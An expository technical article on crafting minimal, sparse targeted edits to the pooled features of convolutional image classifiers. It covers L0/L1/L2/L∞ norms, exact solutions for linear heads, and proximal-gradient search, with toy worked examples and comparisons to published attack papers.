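# Targeted sparse adversarial changes to the intermediate features of image classifiers

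## The classifier, its pooled features and what may be changed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "chainsaw". The common design, a convolutional neural network, works in two stages. The first turns the pixels into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, and the second turns the features into a class. An attacker who wants a wrong answer usually alters the pixels. The attacker can instead add small amounts to a few of the features, so that the second stage produces a class the attacker has chosen, while the picture and the network's learned weights stay the same. This attack is targeted because the attacker picks the class, and sparse because most of the features keep their values.

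### From pixels to a class

*Handwritten Bangla Character Recognition Using The State-of-Art Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) lists the layers of a small network for colour images of 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image. The first layers are convolutional, and each holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights that slide across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the patch under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called the feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A filter together with its map is a channel. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows each convolution and replaces every negative value with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write both steps as max(w·x, 0), where x is the patch and w the filter.

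The network for Bangla characters widens from 128 channels to 256 and then 512, while the maps shrink to 6×6, giving 18,432 numbers. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which leaves 512 pooled features, one per channel. A linear layer holds one weight for every pair of class and feature, and it computes each class's raw score, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features, usually plus a constant. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and softmax preserves the order of the classes, so it can be ignored when the aim is to change the prediction.

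Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the same ending on a larger scale. Their version of the VGGnet classifier had 1,024 channels with 14×14 maps, so pooling reduced about 200,000 numbers to 1,024 before a linear layer scored 1,000 classes. Their formula sums each map instead of averaging it, but the missing factor of 1/196 is the same for every channel, so the weights can absorb it. With this ending, the share of wrong first answers rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for the older AlexNet.

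In the original version of global average pooling, Lin and colleagues gave the last layer exactly one map per class and fed the averages straight into softmax. The pooled features in that network are the logits, so adding to one of them directly changes a class's score. The problem becomes interesting only when a linear layer mixes many features into each score.

### The cut and the change

An ordinary adversarial example is made by changing an image's pixels. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, includes a typical case. VGG-19 classifies a photograph as a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, which is invisible to a person. The attacker replaces the image x with x + η and keeps η small.

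To move the change inside the network, cut the network in two. Write φ(x) for the features that the first part computes from x, and h for the head, the part that turns features into a class. The classifier is then h(φ(x)), and the attack is a vector δ such that

h(φ(x) + δ) = t,

where t is the target class and all weights in φ and h stay fixed. The cut itself is standard. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, split a network this way to explain its decisions, and point out that the head is a simple linear model when only pooling and one dense layer follow the cut. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, define the smallest feature change that alters the prediction. (Their letter h is for the part before the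 cut.) Any wrong class satisfies their definition, and they measure size in ways that do not favour sparse changes, so it is a close relative of the targeted sparse attack and not the same thing.

As an invented example, suppose a head has four features and two classes, and let φ(x) = (2, 1, 0, 5). The weights for "robin" are (1, 0, 0, 1) and those for "owl" are (0, 2, 1, 0), so the logits are 7 and 2. The margin, the current class's logit minus the target's, is 5. Adding δ = (0, 3, 0, −4) changes the features to (2, 4, 0, 1) and the logits to 3 and 8, so the head predicts "owl" with the same 99.3% confidence it had in "robin". A smaller edit, adding 2.6 to the second feature alone, would also have changed the prediction to "owl".

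"Cheapest" needs a measure, and four are in use. For δ = (0, 3, 0, −4):

| Norm | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 2 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 7 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line length | 5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 4 |

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists L0, L2 and L∞ as the three common distance measures for pixel attacks and adds that none matches human perception perfectly. The 4/255 limit in the robin example is an L∞ limit. L0 measures sparsity directly, and L1 is mostly used as a substitute that is easier to minimise.

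The norms used to measure pixel changes also work for features, but the reason for keeping pixel changes small does not apply. A pixel change has to be small to escape notice, and nobody looks at pooled features. Kumari and colleagues therefore based their limit on pixel attacks. They measured how far successful pixel-level adversarial examples moved the values at a given layer, averaged this over the test images, and set the limit at that layer in proportion to the average. Sparsity also has a different meaning for pooled features. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) computes attacks that fool the classifier by altering a few pixels. Each pixel occupies one location, whereas a pooled feature summarises a filter's response over the whole image.

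The size of the feature change δ must be limited, because otherwise the attack always works. For any image x′ that the classifier already assigns to the target class t, setting δ = φ(x′) − φ(x) makes φ(x) + δ equal to φ(x′), so the head returns t. A success rate for direct feature edits is therefore informative only when reported with the number of entries changed and the size of the changes.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. As Guo and colleagues define it, a targeted attempt succeeds only if the model outputs the chosen class, whereas an untargeted attempt succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. An untargeted attacker can in principle run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the smallest change, so the smallest change that causes any error is never larger than the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. The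 choice of target also greatly affects the success rate. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, altered pixels to fool networks other than the one they had used to compute the change. Their best method succeeded in 37.98% of attempts when the target was the class ranked second for the image, and in 1.74% when it was the class ranked 1,000th. A targeted success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters say how they picked the targets.

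### What pooling does to the problem

The most obvious effect is that the attacker's problem is smaller. In the larger network of Zhou and colleagues, an attacker has 1,024 numbers to consider instead of a whole image, and only a linear layer lies between those numbers and the output. This makes exact solutions feasible, which they mostly are not for pixel attacks. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that the true minimum change is generally hard to find because deep networks are non-linear and high-dimensional, and that researchers often fix a limit on the change and search within it.

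Pooling also discards the grid. Any rearrangement of the values in a map leaves the mean unchanged, so very different maps can produce the same pooled feature, and an edit to that feature has no place in the picture attached to it. Raising one average by 1 on a 14×14 map corresponds to 196 units of extra activation, spread in any way at all. (Under max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each map, a stronger response at one position would be enough.)

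Some spatial information survives global average pooling, so Lin and colleagues' statement that pooling "sums out the spatial information" is slightly too strong. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network that ended in global average pooling to name the cell. The network was right every time on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7. When they shuffled the order of the channels after pooling, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% respectively, which shows that the pattern of active channels encoded the position. This network was trained to report positions, which an ordinary classifier never has to do, but Islam and colleagues also report supporting results for networks trained on classification and segmentation. Some channels respond mainly to one region of the image, so an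 edit to one of them is roughly tied to that region.

The last effect is that pooled features cannot be negative, because ReLU leaves no negative values in a map and the mean of non-negative numbers is non-negative. A realistic change must therefore satisfy φₖ(x) + δₖ ≥ 0 for every channel k. In the example above, the fourth feature could fall by 4 because it was 5. If it had been 3, the same change would have produced −1. The linear layer would still compute a score from −1, so a search that ignores this constraint can end on features that no image can produce. A channel already at zero can only increase, so an attacker can remove evidence for the current class only from channels whose features are above zero.

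Whether features must be non-negative depends on where in the network they are taken. Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative feature maps because most recent networks use ReLU. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, take their features from a face-recognition network just before the ReLU, where negative values are normal and the constraint does not apply. Even when a changed feature vector is non-negative, it may be unrealistic because no image produces that combination of values.

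### Why anyone would make such a change

One reason to make these changes is to explain the classifier's predictions. If lowering one channel and raising another turns "robin" into "owl", those channels may explain why the classifier predicted "robin". This is called a counterfactual explanation, and some researchers train a second network to predict which filters to change. Sparsity is nearly required here, because a person can make sense of three altered channels but not three hundred. The floor also matters, because impossible features are a poor guide to how the classifier treats real pictures.

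Stress-testing has looser requirements. Kumari and colleagues found that the later layers of networks trained on altered images to resist them (adversarial training) were still vulnerable to small changes. This result is useful even if nobody could make such changes in practice, because it locates a weakness that tests on pixels alone had missed.

An actual attack requires access to the features. In face recognition, features exist as separate objects. According to Rozsa and colleagues, such systems often drop the network's last layer, average the features of several photographs of a person into a stored template, and accept a new photograph if its features are close enough to the template. Somebody might also intercept features as they pass between two devices that each run part of a network. Assuming such access is demanding, because the threat is real only where an attacker can change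 the features but not the final answer. An attacker who can change the answer has no need to touch the features. Rozsa and colleagues did not assume such access; their attacker altered the photograph.

### Editing features and matching them

That last detail separates two operations that are often both called "feature-space attacks". Many such attacks change only pixels and use features only in the loss, the quantity that the attacker's search tries to reduce. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an early version in which Sabour and colleagues pick a target image from another class, then search within an L∞ limit around the original for an image whose features at some layer resemble the target's. Rozsa and colleagues do much the same with a simpler search. They compute how each pixel affects the squared distance between the current and target features,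 adjust the pixels to reduce that distance, and repeat for up to 500 steps.

The attack by Gao and colleagues is the easiest to mistake for a direct edit, because one of their two methods compares images by the mean and variance of each channel, and the mean of a channel is exactly its pooled value at that layer. But they change only the pixels, under an L∞ limit, so the means can change only as much as those pixel changes allow. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) uses *feature space* in another sense, for changes of colour and style that a network has learned from images. Its output is also a new picture, but with no limit on the pixel change.

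Some methods combine both operations. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, argue that existing feature-level attacks are inefficient because their many steps in pixels amount to a single step in feature space. They perturb the features directly several times, then invert the result into an image. An earlier attack by Kumari and colleagues similarly finds a small harmful change at an inner layer, then looks for pixels that reproduce it. In both cases, the first half edits the features directly, and the second half depends on whether any nearby image has such features.

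Success rates for changing pixels and for editing features directly are not comparable. With randomly chosen targets, the strongest method of Gao and colleagues reached 4.38% when they computed the pixel change on DenseNet-121 and tested it on VGG-19. An attacker who can edit the features without limit reaches 100% by copying them from another image. The 4.38% reflects the difficulty of controlling an unfamiliar network through pixels alone, and is not evidence that either network's head is robust to direct edits.

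## The smallest change when one linear layer follows the pooling

When the head is a single linear layer with only two classes, a few lines of algebra give the smallest edit that produces the target class. If the same head has more classes, a standard optimisation routine gives the smallest edit.

An invented head with four pooled features and three classes, A, B and C, is enough to show both. The image has features φ = (2, 1, 0, 1), and the weights are

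w_A = (2, 0, 0, 1), w_B = (0, 1, 2, 1), w_C = (1, 0, 3, 0).

The logits are 5, 2 and 2, so the head predicts A. The attacker wants B.

### Drawing level with the current class

Leave C aside for the moment. The margin m, which is A's logit minus B's, is 3. Adding δ to the features raises B's logit by w_B·δ and A's by w_A·δ, so the margin shrinks by d·δ, where

d = w_B − w_A = (−2, 1, 2, 0).

B's score equals A's when d·δ = m. Each entry of d is the rate at which raising that feature closes the gap between the two scores. Raising feature 3 by one unit closes the gap by 2, as does lowering feature 1 by one unit. Feature 2 closes it by 1 per unit. Feature 4 has no effect on the gap because its weight is the same for A and B.

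The best edit depends on which norm measures its size. The L1 norm adds up the changes across channels, so the attacker should put the whole change into a channel with the highest rate. That rate is 2, so the edit has an L1 norm of 3/2 = 1.5. The L∞ norm counts only the largest change, so once one channel has moved, the others can move as far without increasing the norm. The attacker should therefore move every useful channel equally. Their rates add up to 5, so the edit has an L∞ norm of 3/5 = 0.6. Under the L2 norm, the steepest direction is d itself, which closes the gap by ‖d‖₂ = 3 per unit of length, so the edit has an L2 norm of 3/3 = 1.

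| Norm | Minimal size | Change δ in the example | Size | Channels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | m/‖d‖₂ | (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| L∞ | m/‖d‖₁ | (−0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 3 |
| L1 | m/‖d‖∞ | (−1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |

The divisor in each row is the dual norm of d. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. The L1 solution changes only one channel, no matter how many the network has.

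*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives these three solutions for a general network, which it replaces with a linear approximation around the current input. However, it approximates the softmax outputs, which are nonlinear even when the logits are linear. For the head above, that approximation gives an L1 minimum of about 3.0, all on feature 3, which is twice the true minimum. The head gives A a probability of 91%, where softmax is fairly flat, so the approximation underestimates how fast an edit closes the gap. Working with the logits avoids this error, because the logits of a linear head are exactly linear in the features.

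The same formulas also work as guarantees. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses Hölder's inequality, by which d·δ is at most the size of δ in one norm times the size of d in the dual norm. No edit with an L1 size below 1.5 can therefore bring B level with A. For a general classifier, the bound has to use the steepest gradient anywhere near the input, which usually makes the guarantee pessimistic. A linear head has the same gradient everywhere, so the bound is exact.

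These sizes depend on how each channel is scaled, a weakness that pixel changes avoid because pixels share one brightness scale. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies m and d alike, so the minimal change stays the same, but rescaling a single channel changes it. Suppose feature 2 were a tenth of its present value and the head's weights for it were ten times as large. Every image would get the same logits as before, but d would become (−2, 10, 2, 0), and the smallest L1 edit would be to raise feature 2 by 0.3. Such a rescaling is always possible in a ReLU network, by scaling a filter's weights and constant down and the head's weights for it up. A claim that some channel needs the smallest change therefore means little unless the experimenter has put the channels on a comparable scale, for instance by dividing each by its typical spread over many images.

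### Why the best direction is not d under an L1 budget

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) also considers how an attacker should change the features before a linear layer, as part of a method for detecting altered images. Its Proposition 1 states that the best change is αd for some α ≥ 0, where d is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Among all the changes the attacker may make, this one shifts the logits of the two classes furthest relative to each other.

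The proof splits any best change into a part along d and a part v at right angles to d. Since d·v = 0, v has no effect on the margin, so dropping it leaves a change of the form αd that does equally well. The attacker must still be allowed to make this shortened change, so Roth and colleagues require the set of allowed changes to be "closed under orthogonal projections".

An L2 budget meets the condition because removing a perpendicular part always reduces a vector's L2 norm. An L1 budget does not meet it. With a budget of 1.5, for example, the edit (−1.5, 0, 0, 0) brings B level with A, but its part along d is (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 0), whose L1 norm of 5/3 exceeds the budget. An attacker who moved only along d would have to stop at 0.3d, where the margin has shrunk by 2.7 and A is still ahead. An L∞ budget of 0.6 fails in the same way, because the edit (−0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0) has the same projection,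 whose largest absolute entry is 0.67.

The condition can also fail because channel values cannot go below zero. Moving along d changes every channel where d is non-zero, and some of these may already be at zero and need to decrease.

For a sparse attack, then, d is a list of rates from which to pick the largest. Proposition 2 survives the change of norm, but it is much weaker. It holds that any change which makes the target win must have d·δ ≥ 0, and the algebra above already requires d·δ to be at least m. (Both propositions concern the features alone. Roth and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether any change of the pixels can achieve the best feature change.)

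### The target must beat every other class

When B is compared only with A, features 1 and 3 have the same rate, 2. Lowering feature 1 by 1.5 gives logits of 2, 2 and 0.5 for A, B and C, so B ties with A, and C is lower. Raising feature 3 by 1.5 gives 5, 5 and 6.5. B again ties with A, but the head predicts C, whose weight on feature 3 is even larger than B's. Huang and colleagues likewise say of their formulas that a change that makes the target tie with the current class is necessary for a targeted success but not sufficient.

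With K classes, the target has K − 1 rivals, and each rival adds one inequality. Write z_j for the original logit of class j. Then B is at least level with every other class when

(w_B − w_j)·δ ≥ z_j − z_B for every j other than B.

In the example there are two of these:

−2δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₃ ≥ 3 (against A)
−δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ + δ₄ ≥ 0 (against C)

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) solves a problem of this form on the pooled features of ImageNet classifiers. The goal is for several chosen classes to score highest, in a chosen order, and a single target is the simplest case. This again takes one inequality fewer than there are classes. Minimising the squared L2 distance from the current features makes the problem a quadratic programme, for which fast solvers exist. The method then adjusts the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the solution, and repeats the process.

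Writing the inequalities out exactly seems to matter most when there are many demands at once. For a single target on ResNet-50, Paniagua and colleagues report 99.9% success, and an older method that uses a hand-designed loss does equally well. For ten targets in a fixed order, their method succeeds 99.8% of the time and the older one 10.0%. All of these rates are for altered images, so they also depend on how well changes to the pixels can produce the intended changes to the features.

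Measuring the change by its L1 size, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …, instead of the squared distance turns the problem into a linear programme, still subject to the inequalities above. Absolute values are not linear, so the standard approach is to write each δₖ as an increase minus a decrease, both non-negative, and minimise the total of all increases and decreases. Solvers handle thousands of such variables and return the true minimum.

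A solution exists if the classifier assigns at least one image to the target class, because the attacker could copy that image's features. Some classes may have no such image. For example, if the head has no constant terms and one class's weights are an average of other classes' weights, its logit is the same average of their logits and can never exceed all of them.

If the features have no bounds, some L1-optimal edit alters at most K − 1 channels. Call a rival tied if the target only just matches it, and suppose an optimal edit alters more channels than there are tied rivals. There are then more unknowns than equations, so the attacker can adjust those channels together while preserving every tie. The adjustment cannot lower the L1 size, which is already minimal, or raise it, because the opposite adjustment would then lower it. The attacker can therefore keep adjusting until one of the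 altered channels returns to its original value or another rival becomes tied. Repeating this leaves no more altered channels than tied rivals, and there are only K − 1 rivals.

For a ten-class problem, this limits the edit to nine channels out of hundreds. For the VGGnet of Zhou and colleagues, with 1,000 classes and 1,024 channels, the limit is 999 channels, which is almost all of them. The number of tied rivals is a better guide, and it can be far smaller, since most of the 1,000 classes may score well below the top. In the three-class example, lowering feature 1 by 1.5 leaves B tied only with A, so one channel is enough.

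The word "some" in the result is necessary because an edit to more than one channel can be just as small. Lowering feature 1 by 0.75 and raising feature 3 by 0.75 also makes a total change of 1.5, and it brings all three logits to 3.5. Every weighted average of that edit and the single-channel edit has the same total change, and keeps B's logit equal to A's and at least as high as C's. A solver may return any of these edits, so an experimenter who reports the number of altered channels should check whether a sparser edit has the same total change.

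### From a tie to a win

All these smallest changes end in a tie, and a strict win requires a slightly larger change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a pixel attack, multiplies the final change by 1.02 to push the image over the boundary. Paniagua and colleagues instead require a lead of 0.2 in every inequality. In the example, that means lowering feature 1 by 1.6 instead of 1.5, which gives logits of 1.8, 2 and 0.4.

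Even so, the head's confidence in B is low. A originally led B by 3 points. To make B lead A by 3 instead, an attacker must shift the difference between their logits by 6, which doubles the L1 norm of the edit to 3. Feature 1 cannot supply all of this change because it starts at 2 and cannot go below zero. Lowering it to zero shifts the difference by 4 points, and raising feature 3 by 1 shifts it by the other 2. The logits become 1, 4 and 3. The minimal edit now needs two channels only because of this lower limit on feature 1.

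### Which target is cheapest

An untargeted attack only has to reach the rival class that requires the smallest change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this geometrically. The features that a linear classifier assigns to class A form a region with flat faces, one for each class that borders it, and the smallest untargeted change moves the features to the nearest face.

The nearest face need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. In the example, B and C both have a logit of 2, but the difference between C's weights and A's is (−1, 0, 3, −1). Its largest entry is 3, so raising feature 3 by 1 brings C level with A, while B needs an L1 change of 1.5. The smallest L2 changes are 0.90 for C and 1 for B, and the smallest L∞ change is 0.6 for both, so whether C's face is nearer than B's depends on the norm.

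Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove the L2 version for linear classifiers. The easiest target is the class with the smallest ratio of margin to the length of the weight difference. They use this ratio to choose targets for pixel attacks on deep networks, replacing weights with gradients. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack fails and their method succeeds, with target classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. They don't test whether the ratio predicts difficulty equally well for direct feature edits, but for a linear head the lemma holds exactly as long as the features have no bounds.

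### Limits on single channels

Besides the floor at zero, an experimenter may set a ceiling for each channel, such as the highest value it reaches on real images, to rule out unrealistic edits. Any such cap limits how much one channel can contribute to the edit. The table shows the edits with the smallest L1 norm when no channel may change by more than a given amount. In every row that has a solution, the edit leaves B tied with A and ahead of C.

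| Largest change allowed per channel | A cheapest L1 edit | L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| no cap | (−1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | (−0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0) | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0) | 1.8 |
| below 0.6 | none | – |

At a cap of 1, using a second channel does not increase the total change, because features 1 and 3 have the same rate. Below 0.75, the attacker also has to use feature 2, which is half as effective, so the total rises. At 0.6, the edit is the L∞ solution. Below 0.6, even moving every channel as far as allowed does not close the gap.

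Against one rival, the rule behind the table is to change the channels in order of their rates, taking each to its limit and stopping partway through the last. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove this for pixels, where the limits come from the brightness range. They maximise the gain for a fixed L1 budget, which leads to the same order. Without limits, the best step changes a single colour value. If the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the limits raise the average number changed to more than twice the budget, so more than 24 for their budget of 12, because a value has on average only about half the range left in the direction it needs to move.

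An earlier paper by Croce and Hein, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), uses exact minimal changes of this kind inside a pixel attack, for all three norms. Finding one takes about as much computation as sorting the coordinates. When the limits on the coordinates put the boundary out of reach, the method gets as close as it can by moving every useful coordinate to its limit. If pooled features have a lower limit but no upper limit, the boundary with a single rival class can be out of reach only when raising a channel never helps, meaning that the rival gives no channel more weight than the current class does.

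Computing an edit without limits and then clipping it to the allowed range works much worse. When Modas and colleagues tried this with an L1 pixel attack on VGG-16, the attack fooled the network almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels, but its success rate fell to 13% after they clipped the values to the valid range. A sparse edit relies on a few large changes, and clipping removes most of their effect. They replaced this method with the one-coordinate-at-a-time rule, which moves on to the next-best coordinate when one reaches its limit. Clipping a sparse edit of pooled features at zero carries the same risk, so the optimisation should include that lower limit from the start.

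With several rivals, the simple ordering no longer suffices, because a channel that is good against one rival may help another. Suppose the attacker may only increase features, as with channels already at zero, or when someone wants to know what evidence would have to be added to the picture. Feature 3 is the fastest channel against A, but using it alone lets C win. The linear programme's minimum is 2, reached by raising features 2 and 3 by 1 each. All three logits are then 5, so B ties with both rivals. This edit alters two channels, the most the K − 1 limit allows. Giving B a lead of 0.2 over both rivals requires raising feature 2 by a further 0.2.

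That edit has the smallest L1 size but is not the sparsest. Raising feature 2 alone by 3 gives logits of 5, 5 and 2, so changing one channel is enough, but the L1 size is then 3 instead of 2.

Modas and colleagues note that minimising the number of altered entries is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Checking single channels is easy for a linear head, since each rival class sets one minimum or maximum on the channel's change. With 1,024 channels, there are only 523,776 pairs, each requiring a small linear programme. There are about 178 million triples, and an exhaustive search of larger sets soon becomes impractical.

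## Finding a sparse change by penalised optimisation

Linear programming finds the smallest edit only when the logits are linear in the features. If several layers follow the cut, the attacker has to search with gradients instead, usually for the δ that minimises

L(h(φ(x) + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖₁,

where h now returns the logits. The loss L is low when the head favours the target t, and λ is the price of each unit of change. The same search also works on a single linear layer, where the exact answer is available as a check.

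Two losses are common. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the target class. It keeps falling as p approaches 1, even after the target has the highest logit. The margin loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, with a lower limit of −κ. Once the target's logit exceeds every other by κ, the margin loss is constant and only the penalty affects the optimisation. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses the margin loss to attack pixels.

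### One step of the search

Ordinary gradient descent handles the L1 penalty badly. The slope of λ|δₖ| jumps from −λ to λ at zero, so the search tends to hop back and forth across zero without landing on it. The proximal-gradient method deals with the penalty separately. With step size η, each step has three parts:

1. Take a gradient step on the loss alone: z = δ − η∇L(δ).
2. Apply a soft threshold: move every entry of z towards zero by ηλ, and set it to exactly zero if its size is ηλ or less.
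3. Project onto the allowed features: wherever φₖ(x) + δₖ would be negative, set δₖ to −φₖ(x).

The gradient only has to pass back through the head, so each step takes much less computation than in a pixel attack. Thresholding and then projecting gives the exact minimum of each step's subproblem, because the penalty and the limits both act on each channel separately. Chen and colleagues prove this for pixels, whose values must lie between 0 and 1.

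In the three-class example, with logits of 5, 2 and 2, target B, λ = 1.2 and η = 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient at δ = 0 is (1.86, −0.95, −1.77, −0.05), so z = (−0.93, 0.48, 0.89, 0.02). Thresholding at 0.6 leaves δ = (−0.33, 0, 0.29, 0). Feature 1 is still well above zero, so the projection changes nothing. As the search continues, the change to feature 3 shrinks and returns to exactly zero after about ten steps, and the search settles on lowering feature 1 by 1.27. An experimenter who stops early may therefore report channels that the finished search would drop.

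Chen and colleagues compared thresholding with a common alternative, which rewrites each pixel as a smooth function that cannot leave the allowed range and then runs an ordinary optimiser. On handwritten digits, raising the L1 weight from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 size of the change from 22.63 to 13.56 with thresholding, but only from 22.46 to 22.27 with the alternative. Both attacks succeeded almost every time, so comparing success rates alone would not have shown that the penalty had little effect in the alternative.

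Penalty weights are hard to compare between papers because Chen and colleagues set the threshold to their L1 weight, whereas the standard method multiplies the weight by the step size. Their effective penalty is therefore the stated weight divided by the step size. A weight of 0.001 with their initial step size of 0.01 is equivalent to λ = 0.1 in the standard method, and the effective penalty grows as the step size shrinks.

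With a linear head, cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so a search with a small enough step size reaches the global minimum from any starting point. This is not guaranteed when the head has several layers, but the attacker can still run the same three operations from several starting points and keep the best successful change found at any step.

### When the penalty stops the attack

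If λ is too large, the best change is δ = 0. Moving channel k slightly away from δ = 0 can reduce the loss at a rate equal to the absolute value of its gradient entry, but it increases the penalty at rate λ. Once λ reaches the largest absolute entry, excluding channels that are already at zero and would have to decrease, no small change lowers the objective. This holds even when several channels move together, because their first-order effects add. With cross-entropy and a linear head, the objective is convex, so larger changes cannot lower it either and δ = 0 is optimal. With a deeper head, the same λ rules out only small changes, and a large change might still lower the objective.

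In the example the largest entry is 1.86, for feature 1. The solutions for several values of λ are:

| λ | Best change δ | Logits of A, B, C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 5, 2, 2 | A |
| 1.2 | (−1.27, 0, 0, 0) | 2.45, 2, 0.73 | A |
| 0.8 | (−1.73, 0, 0, 0) | 1.55, 2, 0.27 | B |
| 0.5 | (−2, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 0 | B |
| 0.35 | (−2, 0, 0.06, 0) | 1, 2.11, 0.17 | B |

As λ decreases from 1.86 to 1, feature 1 falls but A still wins. B wins once λ is below 1. Feature 1 reaches zero near λ = 0.58 and can fall no further. The solution then stays the same until λ is near 0.40, when feature 3 starts to rise. The attack does not need this second channel, because B is already ahead. Feature 3 changes only because cross-entropy keeps falling as B's lead grows. Choosing too small a λ will therefore overstate how many channels the attack needs.

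Cross-entropy generally produces a range of λ in which the change is non-zero but does not switch the prediction to the target. Suppose there are only two classes and no limits on the features, and let d again be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The gradient is −d times the probability of the current class. For a confident prediction, that probability starts close to 1, and it is ½ when the classes tie. So the change becomes non-zero when λ drops below roughly ‖d‖∞, the largest absolute entry of d, but the prediction switches to the target only when λ drops below half of that.

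The original margin does not affect this second limit. At a fixed λ, the success of such an attack depends only on the weights of the two classes, so it succeeds for every image or for none. A plot of success against λ over many pairs of classes would mostly show the spread of those weights, and little about which images are easy to attack.

With the margin loss, the edit changes more abruptly as λ varies. In the example with κ = 0.2, any λ below 2 gives an edit with a total size of 1.6, such as lowering feature 1 by 1.6, and any λ above 2 gives no edit. The loss falls by 2 per unit of edit until the edit achieves the required lead, so if starting the edit lowers the objective, continuing to that point lowers it further. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, call a penalty for breaking a constraint exact if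 some finite weight on it is enough to preserve the constrained solution. For a linear head, a small enough λ therefore gives one of the smallest edits that achieve the required lead, if any edit does. Cross-entropy lacks this property because the amount it falls per unit of edit changes with the probabilities.

### Getting the change over the boundary

The usual remedy is to search for a suitable λ for each image. Chen and colleagues fix the L1 weight and vary the weight on the loss instead, since increasing it also lowers the relative penalty on a change. They run nine rounds of binary search with 1,000 steps each and keep the smallest successful change. Kanzow and Weiß start with a heavy sparsity penalty and reduce it by a tenth at a time until the prediction changes.

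The attacker can also require a lead by setting κ in the margin loss. With cross-entropy, the attacker has to reduce λ further. In the two-class case, a lead of κ requires λ = ‖d‖∞/(1 + e^κ), so if ‖d‖∞ is 2, a lead of 3 requires λ of about 0.09. Chen and colleagues found that a very large κ can make pixel changes less successful when they are transferred to another network, because the optimiser may fail to reach the required lead.

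Refitting chooses the channels and the size of the change in separate steps. The attacker runs the penalised search, notes which channels it altered, and solves again for those channels without the L1 penalty in the loss. At λ = 1.2 in the example, the search selects feature 1 but stops 0.45 logits short of a tie. Solving for feature 1 alone, with a required lead of 0.2, lowers it by 1.6 and makes B win. The second solve has to minimise the size of the change subject to the lead, because minimising cross-entropy without a penalty would push feature 1 to zero.

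Refitting can also improve a successful attack. Suppose features may only increase. As λ falls, the penalised cross-entropy search starts raising feature 3 at 1.77 and feature 2 at 0.87, and B draws level with A at 0.6. By then feature 2 has risen by 1.46 and feature 3 by 0.77, a total of 2.23. A linear programme restricted to these two features finds the true minimum total, which is 2. The search overshoots because minimising cross-entropy also keeps C's probability low, which the attacker does not need as long as B scores highest.

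Changing only the selected channels may also fail to produce the target class. In this version of the example, a search with λ = 1 selects only feature 3, which cannot make B win on its own, so the attacker has to lower λ and select again.

### Elastic net, counting penalties and greedy selection

An elastic net adds a squared L2 penalty to the L1 penalty. Chen and colleagues use it for their pixel attack, which becomes the older L2 attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* when the L1 weight is zero. The squared term penalises one large change more than two changes of half the size, so it spreads the change across channels with similar effects. In the example, the elastic-net edit that brings B level with A and C uses three channels if the L1 weight is zero. Once that weight is at least 1.5 times the L2 weight, the edit becomes (−0.75, 0, 0.75, 0). The elastic net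 never selects the single-channel edit (−1.5, 0, 0, 0), which has the same L1 size but twice the squared length. It gives a unique and stable answer where L1 alone leaves a tie, but uses extra channels.

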